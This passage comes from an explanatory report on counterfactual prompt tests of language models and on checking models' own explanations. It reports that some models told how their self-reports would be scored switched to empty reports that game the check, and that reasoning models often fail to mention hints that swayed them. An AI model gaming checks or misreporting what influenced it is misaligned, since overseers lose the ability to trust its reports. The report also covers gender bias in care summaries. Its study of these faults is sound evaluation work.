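3. Have two lawyers answer the same questions about each draft without consulting each other.
4. Match the numbers to the prompts only after all the answers are in.

Agreement between the lawyers shows whether the question is clear enough to use. Suppose they read 100 drafts. Both find an exemption in 35 and neither finds one in 50, so they agree on 85%. One lawyer found 40 exemptions in total and the other 45, which means they would agree on 51% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

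κ = (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.69

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The 15 disputed drafts may show that the lawyers need a better definition of an exemption, for example one that makes clear whether a longer deadline for small firms counts.

The main drawback is the time it takes. At ten minutes per draft, each lawyer needs about 67 hours to read 400 drafts. It is usually more practical to have experts read a random sample of each prompt's drafts and use their answers to estimate the error rates of a program or judge model that reads all of them.

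### When the measure reacts to the swapped word

Drafts about the rival will often contain the rival's name. If a judge model associates that company with lax safety, it may rate a clause as lenient because of the name, and the tester would then mistake a bias in the judge for a bias in the drafter. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) summarises several earlier studies in which names or pronouns shifted language models' decisions.

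One precaution is to mask the word before scoring, as in the first step of the blinded reading. Pauli and colleagues replaced the gendered words in their messages with neutral ones and ran the judge again. The new results correlated with the old ones at 0.991 for the messages and 0.987 for a second set, of political arguments, so the judge was probably not just reacting to words like "brother". But the correlations would be just as high if every difference had shrunk by half, so they don't show that the differences stayed the same size. Changing the judge affected the results more, with correlations of 0.852 and 0.814.

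Masking can also remove part of a real effect. In one of Pauli and colleagues' examples, Llama begins a message to a brother with "Hey bro" but uses no such greeting in one to a sister. The greeting reveals the recipient's gender, but it also changes the tone, which the tester would want to measure.

The other precaution is to score matched texts, which differ only in the swapped word. Suppose a judge gives the drafts about the developer an average strictness of 6.0 and those about the rival 6.6. The tester then replaces the developer's name with the rival's in the first set and has the judge score it again. If the average rises to 6.4, the name accounts for 0.4 points of the gap, because nothing else changed, and the drafts themselves account for only 0.2. The tester should also put the developer's name into the drafts about the rival and have those scored again. Since Popov found that bias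 varies from document to document, using all the drafts from the test is safer than using a few sample sentences.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) extends this idea to other features. It defines scoring bias as a systematic difference between the scores of two inputs that differ only in ways irrelevant to their meaning, and it builds such pairs by changing an answer's tone, confidence or attribution while keeping the facts the same. Deciding what is irrelevant is difficult. For example, one of the edits inserts an academic-style citation, which a reader could reasonably count as evidence.

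### Testing whole distributions

Coded features measure only the differences that somebody thought to look for. A *permutation test* on embeddings checks whether the two sets of drafts differ in any way that the embedding captures.

For a tiny example, suppose an embedding consists of a single number. The three original drafts are at 0, 1 and 3, and the three altered drafts are at 4, 6 and 7. A useful way to compare them is the energy distance:

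energy distance = 2 × (mean distance between the piles) − (mean distance within the original pile) − (mean distance within the altered pile)

The nine distances between the piles average 4.33. Within each pile, the average is 1.33, counting each draft's distance of zero from itself. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 4.33 − 1.33 − 1.33 = 6.0.

As in the test for sampling noise, the tester compares this distance with the distances from other ways of dividing the six drafts into two piles of three. There are 20 possible divisions, including the real one. Only the real division and the same division with the piles swapped give a distance as large as 6.0, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Three drafts per prompt can therefore never give a significant result at the usual threshold of 0.05, however different the drafts are. With four per prompt, there are 70 divisions, and the smallest possible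 p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. For larger piles, a computer tries a random selection of divisions.

Two sets of drafts can have the same average and still differ, as with the number of exemptions per draft, so comparing only their average positions, though simpler, can miss a difference. The energy distance would detect it, as would a closely related statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which *CondRelBench* (2026) used for this reason when comparing texts from different sources.

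Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a version specifically for language models, called distribution-based perturbation analysis. It works as follows:

1. Run the original and altered prompts k times each.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of original drafts. This shows how much drafts vary by chance.
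3. Calculate the similarity of every original draft to every altered one.
4. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are, for example with the Jensen-Shannon divergence.
5. Shuffle all the drafts into two random piles, repeat steps 2 to 4, and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one.

The fifth step has to shuffle drafts, not similarities. Each draft contributes to many similarities, so one unusual draft can change many of them. Shuffling the similarities separately would treat them as independent evidence.

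Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a medical question, adding an instruction to answer in a certain role. They expected roles such as "doctor" and "nurse" to make no difference and roles such as "comedian" and "child" to change the answers. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, but two of the four other roles did.

But the results depended heavily on the tester's choice of distance measure and embedding model. The Jensen-Shannon divergence found a significant effect for two of the eight roles, while the energy distance found one for all eight. In a separate comparison, one embedding model led to significant effects for three roles, and three other models led to significant effects for all eight. Rauba and colleagues stress that the roles' relative effects were fairly consistent, with "comedian" and "child" usually near the top. This supports the ranking,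 but a tester who wants to know whether a role has any effect could get either answer. Testers therefore need to choose the measure and the embedding model before the test. The follow-up by Rauba and colleagues, *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), uses the energy distance.

The eight significant results may all be correct. Telling the model to act as a doctor probably changes its answers slightly, and a sensitive test can detect very small changes. With enough drafts, rewording the ministry's memo would probably also give a significant result. The tester should therefore compare the energy distance for the rival's name with the distances for paraphrases. The tester should mask the firms' names in the drafts first, because otherwise the test may only detect that the names differ.

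Long prompts are a further problem, and a ministry's memo can easily exceed 900 tokens. When Rauba and colleagues lengthened the question to 800 or 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect. The added instruction may matter less in a long prompt, or the test may be less able to detect its effect.

### Letting a model propose the difference

A significant permutation test shows that two sets of drafts differ, but not how. One way to find out how is to show a language model some drafts from both sets and ask it to describe the difference. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) proposed scoring each description by how well it lets people tell which set a text came from. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), GPT-3 generated 60 hypotheses at a time, and a second model filtered out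 those that didn't fit the texts.

A model will always find something to say about two piles, including two piles from the same prompt, so the important step is checking the proposal on new texts. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, do it like this:

1. Split the prompts into two groups, one for finding differences and one for checking them.
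2. Show a model about 20 pairs of responses from the first group and ask for a description of how they differ.
3. Show a second model the description and one response from the second group, without revealing its source. The model scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits each side of the description.
4. Test whether the scores differ between the two sources, and correct for the number of descriptions so that only about 5% of the accepted ones should be false.

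The method was built to compare two versions of a model, but its first trial in effect compared prompts. A hidden instruction gave the model one of 36 personas. The method identified the persona in every run, although on average only 65% of the topics led to a matching description.

The method also correctly found no differences in how a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books answered questions about values and personality. None of the 135 differences it proposed passed the check. However, with a different set of prompts, which asked the model to complete texts about people and other subjects, an average of ten out of 50 proposed differences passed. A null result therefore applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

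Accepted descriptions are often long and combine several differences, because every extra clue helps the second model guess the source. A description such as "The drafts about the rival are more formal, set shorter deadlines and contain fewer exemptions" can pass the check even if the part about exemptions is false. The tester should split the description into separate claims and test each one as a coded feature on new drafts.

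Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, recommend reporting two numbers for each description. Frequency is how often the described behaviour distinguishes the two responses in a pair, and accuracy is how often it then points to the right source. In one test, they compared a model with a version trained on risky financial advice. The description that the second version gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%. The net difference is

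frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1) = 0.034 × 1 = 0.034

A description that applies to every pair but is only 51.7% accurate, barely better than a coin toss, can have the same net difference as one that rarely applies but is always accurate. When the descriptions are signs of harm, the rare but reliable one deserves more attention.

In their other test, they examined a model that its developers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods they compared missed this assumption, because few of the prompts gave the model any reason to reveal it. The methods did detect that the model wrote shorter and less detailed answers, but this was only a side effect of the training.

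### Omissions

The most serious difference between two drafts may be something one of them leaves out. Word lists can't flag a missing penalty unless someone thought to include words for penalties, and removing one sentence from a ten-page draft barely changes its embedding. A judge or lawyer who sees only the draft may not realise anything is missing.

Abdulhai and colleagues describe a student essay that listed several objections to self-driving cars, including that they would take profit from other parts of the economy, before concluding in their favour. GPT-5 mini's revision reduced these objections to a statement that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. The revision reads well and reaches the same conclusion, and a reader without the original would not notice that the specific objections were missing.

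To find omissions, the tester has to start from the request instead of the draft. For the ministry's memo, the tester lists everything the clause ought to contain, such as who has to report, what counts as an incident, the deadline, the authority that receives the report, and the penalty. A reader or model then checks each draft against the list. The outcome measure for each item is the share of drafts that omit it. If the penalty is missing from 20% of the drafts about the developer and 5% of those about the rival, the firm's name affects the draft even if no sentence in it looks biased.

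A shorter draft usually omits more. If one prompt leads to shorter drafts, the tester should check whether they omit a little of everything or mainly the items that burden the firm. Both patterns are effects of the edit to the prompt, but only the second suggests that the model favours someone.

Comparing how often a rare omission occurs in two sets of drafts takes many runs. Suppose four of the 200 drafts about the developer lack any duty to report, while all 200 about the rival include one. If the name had no effect, all four would still fall in the same set about one time in eight. The result is therefore weak evidence of an effect, but four draft laws without their central duty are a problem whatever the cause.

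### Detectable and consequential differences

A difference can be statistically certain and still change almost no decisions, as with the gender swaps in the biographies of professors and nurses. Popov's filename effects of 0.1 to 0.2 points are far too consistent to be chance, but they would change the decision on a manuscript only if its score was close to the journal's threshold. He argues that whether to correct for them depends on the consequences of the errors.

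A drafting test can measure consequences more directly by applying each clause to cases. The tester writes 20 short incident descriptions and has blinded lawyers decide which incidents the firm would have to report under each draft. Suppose again that exemptions appear in 45% of the drafts about the developer and 30% of those about the rival. If a typical exemption covers only one of the 20 incidents, the firm's name changes the share of reportable incidents by 0.15 × 5%, or 0.75 percentage points. If it covers every incident the firm is still investigating, and the firm is still investigating 16 of the 20, the share changes by 12 points.

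## Finding which part of the prompt matters, and checking the model's own account

In the ministry example, the tester suspected the firm's name from the start, but often the tester doesn't know which part of the prompt to suspect. An official may notice that most of the drafts contain an exemption and want to know which of the memo's 40 sentences leads the model to include it. The tester then has to look for a small edit to the memo that makes the exemption disappear from the drafts.

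Asking the model why it wrote the exemption takes less work. The answer may be wrong, but the tester can check it by changing the cause the model gave and running the prompt again.

### Searching for a small edit

A *counterfactual explanation* is an edit to a system's input that reverses its decision. For a lending program, the explanation might be that the applicant would have received the loan if the loan amount had been $16,000 lower. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the idea to generated text.

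A lending program usually gives the same application the same answer, but a language model may drop an exemption from a draft just because it was run again. Goethals and colleagues therefore run each version of the prompt several times, have a classifier score every output, and combine the scores into one number, such as the average. An edit counts as an explanation if it moves that number across a threshold. For example, they had GPT-2 write 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". The average sentiment was negative but became positive when they removed "horrible". Many of the new stories were still negative, so a stricter threshold could have led to a different explanation or to none.

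Their search algorithm, PCE-1, works like this:

1. Split the prompt into parts, such as words or sentences.
2. Run the full prompt several times and calculate the combined score. If it isn't above the threshold, stop, because there is nothing to explain.
3. Replace one part with underscores, run the prompt the same number of times, and calculate the new score. Do this for every part.
4. Record each part whose removal alone brings the score below the threshold. Each of these is a complete explanation.
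5. Try pairs of the remaining parts, then larger sets, starting with the parts whose removal lowered the score most. Record every set that brings the score below the threshold, and skip any larger set that contains it.
6. Stop after a fixed number of explanations or a time limit. In the case studies, these were five explanations and 60 seconds.

The underscores show the model that something is missing, which plain deletion would not. Skipping in the fifth step keeps unnecessary parts out of the explanations.

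The number of runs grows quickly when the search includes combinations of sentences. With ten runs per version, testing each sentence of a 40-sentence memo on its own takes 400 runs. Testing every pair takes another 7,800, and every set of three another 98,800.

### Headlines, toxic text and stories

Goethals and colleagues tried the algorithm on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In the first case study, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled each story as left, centre or right. The researchers looked for words that, when masked, brought the share of right-leaning stories below five in ten. Each model wrote right-leaning stories in eight of ten runs for the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". With Llama, masking "RFK" was enough, and so was masking "accusation" and "after" together. With OLMo, masking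 any one of five words was enough, including "Trump" but also "to".

Masking "to" cut the number of right-leaning stories from eight to one, a drop too large to be chance. But the word has no political content, so the model may have reacted to the gap in the headline. Since the search stops at five explanations, a gap almost anywhere might have worked. The tester should compare each edit with a gap elsewhere or with a paraphrase.

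Smaller drops could easily be chance. If a headline leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time, an edit with no effect will produce fewer than five right-leaning stories in ten runs about one time in six. A tester who edits ten words, none of which matters, has an 84% chance of finding at least one false explanation. The tester should therefore repeat every successful edit with fresh runs before believing the result.

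The words' link to right-leaning stories held for new headlines. Goethals and colleagues picked the 20 words with the strongest link and found 100 unused headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8% of the time for these headlines and 38.3% for random ones. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the first rate to 31.4%. This suggests that the words matter, though the researchers didn't try synonyms for other words in the same headlines.

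In the second case study, the researchers ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each and looked for words that made the output toxic. To count as an explanation, an edit to the prompt had to bring the toxic share below 5 in 100. OLMo wrote 6 toxic texts in 100 runs of one prompt about the website Breitbart, so an edit with no effect would pass 28% of the time. The researchers also built new prompts around five random words. Prompts with words from the explanations led to toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for words from the most toxic prompts in general. With 100 prompts of each type and standard deviations of about 15 points, that gap could easily be chance.

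In the third case study, the researchers masked whole sentences in long story prompts. Masking one or two sentences often lowered the score for negative sentiment from nearly 1 to 0. But when they paraphrased the sentences the search had found, the average score fell only from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the drop came from paraphrasing anything at all. The comparison is a little less clear because nearly a third of the random choices were also in an explanation.

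A search can also find nothing. If a model adds exemptions to almost any reporting clause, no deletion from the memo will remove them. Goethals and colleagues note that an empty result can be informative, because it suggests the cause is in the system rather than the prompt. However, the search may have run out of time before it reached the right combination of deletions.

### When two sentences each suffice alone

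Suppose sentence A of the ministry's memo says that reporting will be expensive for small firms, and sentence B says that a neighbouring country exempts research systems. Either could prompt the model to write an exemption. The table gives made-up exemption rates for two possible models, one that needs only one of the sentences and one that needs both:

| Sentences in the memo | Either sentence suffices | Both sentences needed |
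|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | 70% |
| Only A | 70% | 20% |
| Only B | 70% | 20% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% |

Suppose that removing two sentences from the prompt lowers the rate by 50 points. If either sentence alone is enough to keep the rate up, a tester who removes one at a time will find no effect and may conclude that neither matters. If both are needed, removing either one lowers the rate by the full 50 points, and the separate effects add up to 100 points, twice the sentences' combined effect.

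With a threshold of 50%, PCE-1 gets both cases right. If either sentence suffices, no single removal works, so the algorithm tries pairs and reports A and B together. If both are needed, it reports A and B as two separate explanations. When an exemption depends on a combination of sentences, removing any part of it prevents the exemption, so no single sentence can be called the cause.

The story prompts include an argument about dog ownership with two redundant sentences. In one, any infringement of dog ownership is immoral, and in the other, any coercion against a person's dog is immoral. Masking either sentence alone didn't bring OLMo's negative score down to the threshold, but masking both lowered it from 0.99 to 0. Explanations in the story study averaged 2.2 sentences. Those for headlines and toxic text averaged about 1.1 words, so a single word was usually enough.

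One popular way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages a part's effect over every order in which a tester could remove the parts. If either sentence alone is enough to produce the exemption, the first removal has no effect and the second lowers the rate by 50 points. If the model needs both, the first removal lowers the rate by 50 points and the second has no effect. Each sentence averages 25 points in both cases, but the official has to delete both sentences to get rid of the exemption in the first case and only one in the second. The full calculation is also impractical on a limited budget, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, because the number of combinations doubles with every part, reaching more than a trillion for forty sentences.

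### Checking an explanation by intervention

A model's own explanation can narrow the search. The tester can check it as follows:

1. Have the model write a draft and ask which parts of the prompt influenced it.
2. Change one part that the model named and keep the rest.
3. Run both versions many times and compare the outcome measure.
4. Do the same with some parts that the model didn't name.

Without the fourth step, the tester can't discover an influence that the model left out. Zhang and colleagues show that skipping it can also reward bad explanations. In their method, a model gives each of m factors an importance p between 0 and 1. The tester then replaces a factor several times and records D, the share of replacements that change the answer. The score is

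score = 1 − (1/m) × Σ (pⱼ − Dⱼ)²

Each check takes extra runs, but testers should still reserve some checks for factors chosen without regard to the model's report. If they check mainly the factors that the model called important, the model can score highest by reporting that nothing influenced it, because nobody will check that claim. Even an honest report that names factors loses some points, because D is only an estimate and has errors. When the researchers told commercial models how their reports would be scored, the models switched almost completely between honest and empty reports, depending on the checking rule.

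A sensible report can look false under this score when sentences in the prompt are redundant. Suppose a model's answer changes only when sentences A and B are both replaced, and the model gives each an importance of 1. Replacing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so both values of D are 0 and the score is 1 − (1 + 1)/2 = 0, the lowest possible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changing one factor at a time can't detect interactions.

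### News summaries and medical advice

A broader test is whether a reader can predict from an explanation what the model will do with a different input. Researchers call this *counterfactual simulatability*. If a model answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim, a reader will expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If the model then answers that starfish don't swim, its explanation was misleading, even though its answer about dolphins was correct.

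*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from yes-or-no questions to longer texts. GPT-4 Turbo summarised news articles and answered patients' questions from a Taiwanese health website, and explained each output. It then wrote three new inputs for each explanation. Since nobody can predict a summary's exact wording, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into separate points. Students checked whether each new input fitted the explanation and, if it did, counted how many of the expected points appeared in the new output.

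| | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |
| New inputs that fitted the explanation | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Expected points found in the output | 81–89% | 51–59% |

The ranges cover explanations written before and after the output. A larger test used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Across these models, the share of expected points was 66–93% for news and 46–66% for medical advice.

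Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain general skills better than decisions that depend on detailed knowledge. A small added detail can completely change medical advice, for example if a patient with chest pain during exercise mentions a new caffeine supplement. But the two tasks, news summarization and medical advice, weren't equally hard to explain. The researchers told the models to keep the news explanations abstract, and one example was that a summary should include the key event, which a reader would expect without any explanation. The medical explanations made more specific predictions. Errors in splitting them also make their lower figures hard to interpret.

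### What the explanation adds

To find out how much an explanation helps, the tester has to compare predictions made with and without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed a predictor model a question, the tested model's answer, and a second question. The predictor guessed how the tested model would answer the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two-stage design, as does *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which also includes human readers. Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

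gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82%, for example, the gain is 7/25, or 28%.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. In most of the datasets, the two questions in a pair came from real records that differed in at most two features. The explanations improved the predictions for every model, by 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own behaviour that an outside observer lacks.

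But about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It did nothing and cited a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men. Each model answered each question only once, so some of the failures may be sampling noise, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this dilemma.

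### Asking the model for the edit

A tester can also ask the model for an edit that would change its answer. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) did this in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets. Each model answered a question, revised the question so that its answer would change to one the researchers had chosen, and then answered the revised question.

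In one example, a Llama model correctly calculated that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. The researchers asked it to change the problem so that the answer became 25. The model raised the first portion of jelly beans from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, but it answered 26. Raising the portion to 3.5 pounds would have made the answer 25.

When the researchers simply asked the models to revise maths problems, the edits worked at most 13% of the time if the models answered the revised question without seeing the earlier exchange. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the edits worked 42% to 99% of the time. However, some of the successful edits were almost complete rewrites, which reveal little about which words mattered. The researchers also asked the models to first identify the parts of the question behind their answer and then change only those.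 This raised Mistral Small's success rate on the maths problems from 0% to over 70%, but no other model exceeded 10%.

With the earlier exchange left in view, Mistral Small's rate on the maths problems rose from 0% to 86% for the simple request, perhaps because the model had access to the answer it was supposed to reach. For the two-step request, the rate fell to 1%. A tester should therefore run the revised prompt in a new session.

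Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test in *Beyond Accuracy*, using 150 medical exam questions. They asked six models for the smallest realistic change to each case that would make a specified wrong option correct. They counted an edit as valid if the model then chose that option and a judge model found the change plausible and small enough. Only 228 of the 900 edits (25.3%) were valid. One valid edit raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of a blood thinner.

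The most common failure, in 385 of the 672 invalid edits, was that the answer stayed the same. For example, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman and still gave its original answer. Another 175 edits changed too much, 104 just restated the desired answer, and the program couldn't read the other eight. A model could do well on the exam and still produce few valid edits. A version of DeepSeek R1 answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but produced valid edits for only 10.0%, while MedGemma 27B answered 87.1% correctly and produced valid edits for 63.3%.

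The target was the first option on the list that differed from the model's answer, so there may have been no small change that would make it correct. No clinician checked the judgments, and GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the models being tested, made most of them. In both studies, the model has to understand the subject as well as its own behaviour. A model that is bad at arithmetic will propose bad edits to a maths problem even if it can accurately report which numbers it used.

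### Reasoning that leaves out an influence

The reasoning that many models write before an answer might be a better record of what influenced it than an explanation written afterwards. Researchers test this reasoning by adding a hint that points to one option in a multiple-choice question. If the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert could influence models' answers even when their written reasoning never mentioned the cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six types of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

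Young repeated the test with 12 open models, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026, on 498 questions. The rate at which they acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 don't apply to reasoning models in general. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that played on the models' tendency to agree with the user. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

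A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they recognise. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an official who receives only the finished draft usually won't learn about the influence.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. Some answers may also have changed by chance, or because the prompt contained extra text, regardless of what the hint said. If a fifth of the changes happened for these reasons, a model that acknowledged every real influence would score 80%. Hint tests therefore need the same noise and paraphrase baselines as any other counterfactual prompt test. Neither Young nor Mayne and colleagues tested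 the leading closed models of mid-2026, which may behave differently.

### What a mismatch shows

Suppose the model attributes its exemptions to the cost of compliance and never mentions the firm, but naming the rival instead of the developer lowers the exemption rate. If the drop is larger than the change a paraphrase causes, the explanations as a group leave out something that influences the drafts. The official still can't dismiss the explanation of any particular draft, because the average effect doesn't show which exemptions depended on the name.

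An omission doesn't show that the model is hiding something, because it may be unable to report the influence. Mayne and colleagues found that when models predicted people's incomes, changing the level of education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, but changing sex, race or age made hardly any difference. If the models were trying to hide social bias, we would expect the opposite. The pattern fits better with models having difficulty describing how they use the most relevant facts.

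The opposite mismatch is harder to interpret. If the model's explanation attributes the exemption to cost, but the rate stays the same when the tester deletes the sentence about cost, the explanation may be false. But another sentence may have been enough to produce the exemption by itself, the memo may mention cost elsewhere, or the test may have had too few runs to detect the change. Deleting the other likely sentences along with the first would help check for redundancy.

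Whether changing one cue is a fair test depends on the claim being tested. If changing the firm's name reliably shifts the draft, that refutes the claim that the firm's identity made no difference. But the claim that cost mattered could still be true even if a single deletion has no effect. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for changing only one concept at a time, since models often respond to combinations. Changing two features at once is more realistic, but if the prediction fails, the tester can't tell which feature the explanation got wrong.

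A match can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because most lawyers would guess cost first. A better test is to ask the model in advance how often it would write an exemption if the memo named the rival, left out the cost sentence, or both. A lawyer who hasn't seen the model's explanation can make the same three predictions. If the lawyer does just as well, the tester has no evidence that the model's predictions rely on special access to how it drafts.

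## What tests found when the person described was changed

Researchers have run counterfactual prompt tests on police reports, reference letters and summaries of care records, changing the gender or race of the person described. Readers of these drafts may decide whether to charge a suspect, which applicant to hire or how much home care someone gets.

### Counterfactual fairness

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, judges summaries of care records by a standard called *counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A program meets the standard if its output for a person would be the same had that person's gender, race or other protected attribute been different. As a formula:

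P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | A = a, X = x), for all y

Here Ŷ is the program's output, A is the protected attribute and X is everything else known about the person. The person's actual attribute value is a, and a′ is any other value. The arrow means setting the attribute to that value. For a language model, the condition requires the original and altered prompts to produce the same distribution of drafts.

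Care summaries can't literally meet this condition, because one version says "Mr" and the other "Mrs". Rickman instead compares features of the text, such as tone and topics. Passing this test shows that a model is fair only on the features compared.

The condition also applies to each person separately, but most tests report averages. If a model played down the illnesses of half the women in a sample and exaggerated those of the other half, the average difference from men could be zero even though the model treated every woman unfairly.

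Kusner and colleagues let anything that depends on the attribute change with it. If a woman had been born a man, she might have had a different career, pension and medical history. Rickman keeps all of that fixed and changes only the words that show gender in the care note. This avoids guessing how the person's life would have differed, and it answers the narrower question of how a model reacts to the note.

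### Care notes in two versions

The notes came from a London local authority, whose social workers had written short portraits of older people's needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words. He removed duplicates and any portrait that would describe a different situation if the person's gender were changed, such as one that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. The study therefore doesn't cover cases where a difference between men and women might be justified.

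He prepared and summarised the remaining notes like this:

1. Llama 3 copied each note with the instruction to reproduce it exactly. The copies were almost exact, but the model corrected spelling and punctuation.
2. Llama 3 then rewrote the clean copy with the gender changed.
3. A program split both versions into sentences and counted the words in each. If the counts differed, leaving aside gendered words such as "woman", Rickman dropped the pair.
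4. Four models summarised both versions at six settings for the maximum length.

The first step deals with the problem that Reber and colleagues solved by rewriting twice. Without it, only one version would have contained the social worker's typos. The third step catches added and deleted words, but it would miss "weak" replacing "frail", since the word count stays the same.

The final set had 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women and 256 about men. Four models wrote a total of 29,616 summaries: BART and T5, both from 2019, and two small models from 2024, Google's Gemma (7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion).

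### A sentiment scorer that failed its own test

Rickman considered three programs for scoring the summaries' sentiment. He first checked each one for gender bias by having it score both versions of the input notes. One, based on the DistilBERT model, gave the male and female versions significantly different scores, so he rejected it.

The other two, Regard and SiEBERT, showed no significant bias on the notes, but their scores were barely correlated (0.09). Regard rated longer summaries as more positive, while SiEBERT rated them as more negative. Neither was trained on health or care records, so it is unclear what they measure in a sentence about incontinence.

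Rickman analysed the scores with a regression, which in simplified form is

sentiment = b₀ + b₁ × model + b₂ × male + b₃ × (model × male) + b₄ × maximum length + note + error

The "note" term gives each care note its own starting level, because a note about a stroke will lead to a gloomier summary than one about a sore knee, whatever the person's gender. The b₃ term lets the effect of gender differ between models. BART is the reference model, so its gender effect is b₂ alone and Gemma's is b₂ + b₃. With SiEBERT's scores, Gemma's gender effect is −0.0094 − 0.0330 = −0.0424, so its summaries of men scored about 0.042 lower than its summaries of women on a scale from 0 to 1.

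These are the average differences for all four models. A positive number means that the summaries of women were more positive:

| Summarising model | Regard | SiEBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.0069 | +0.0420 |
| Llama 3 | −0.0021 | −0.0055 |
| BART | −0.0036 | +0.0094 |
| T5 | −0.0049 | −0.0100 |

Both scorers showed a significant difference for Gemma and for T5, and for each model the direction was the same under both scorers. T5's summaries, unlike Gemma's, were more positive about men. Neither scorer showed a significant difference for Llama 3.

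Llama 3's null result is more informative than most because we can estimate how large a missed effect could be. The 95% interval for SiEBERT, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.014 to +0.003, which excludes a difference as large as Gemma's. The test was also sensitive enough to detect an effect in Gemma with the same notes and scorers.

### What Gemma wrote about men and women

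A more positive summary can be bad for the person it describes, since local authorities allocate care according to need. Rickman counted words to find out what lay behind the scores. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, and these are some of the counts:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
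| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |

Summaries of men contained about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms than summaries of women. The word "text" appeared much more often in summaries of women because Gemma often began them with what "the text describes", while it began summaries of men by describing the man.

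In one pair of drafts, the man "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman with the same note is independent and manages her personal care "despite her limitations". In another pair, the man went to hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "health complications". Llama 3's drafts showed no significant difference between men and women in any theme or any single word.

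A model could create such a contrast by leaving out a woman's illness or by inventing one for a man. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original notes. He found only 18 invented diagnoses, 11 of them for women, so Gemma's differences came mainly from omissions.

The older models tended to select different facts for men and women. Given the same note, T5 wrote "He is fine" about a man and "She was dishevelled" about a woman. BART included a sentence about unwise decisions in one woman's summary but not in the man's. It used the word "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, but the difference is not significant. Rickman argues that even one such sentence could affect how a care worker treats someone. That may be true, but the models ran at their default temperature, so BART might have left the sentence out of a second summary of the same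 woman.

### How far the care result holds

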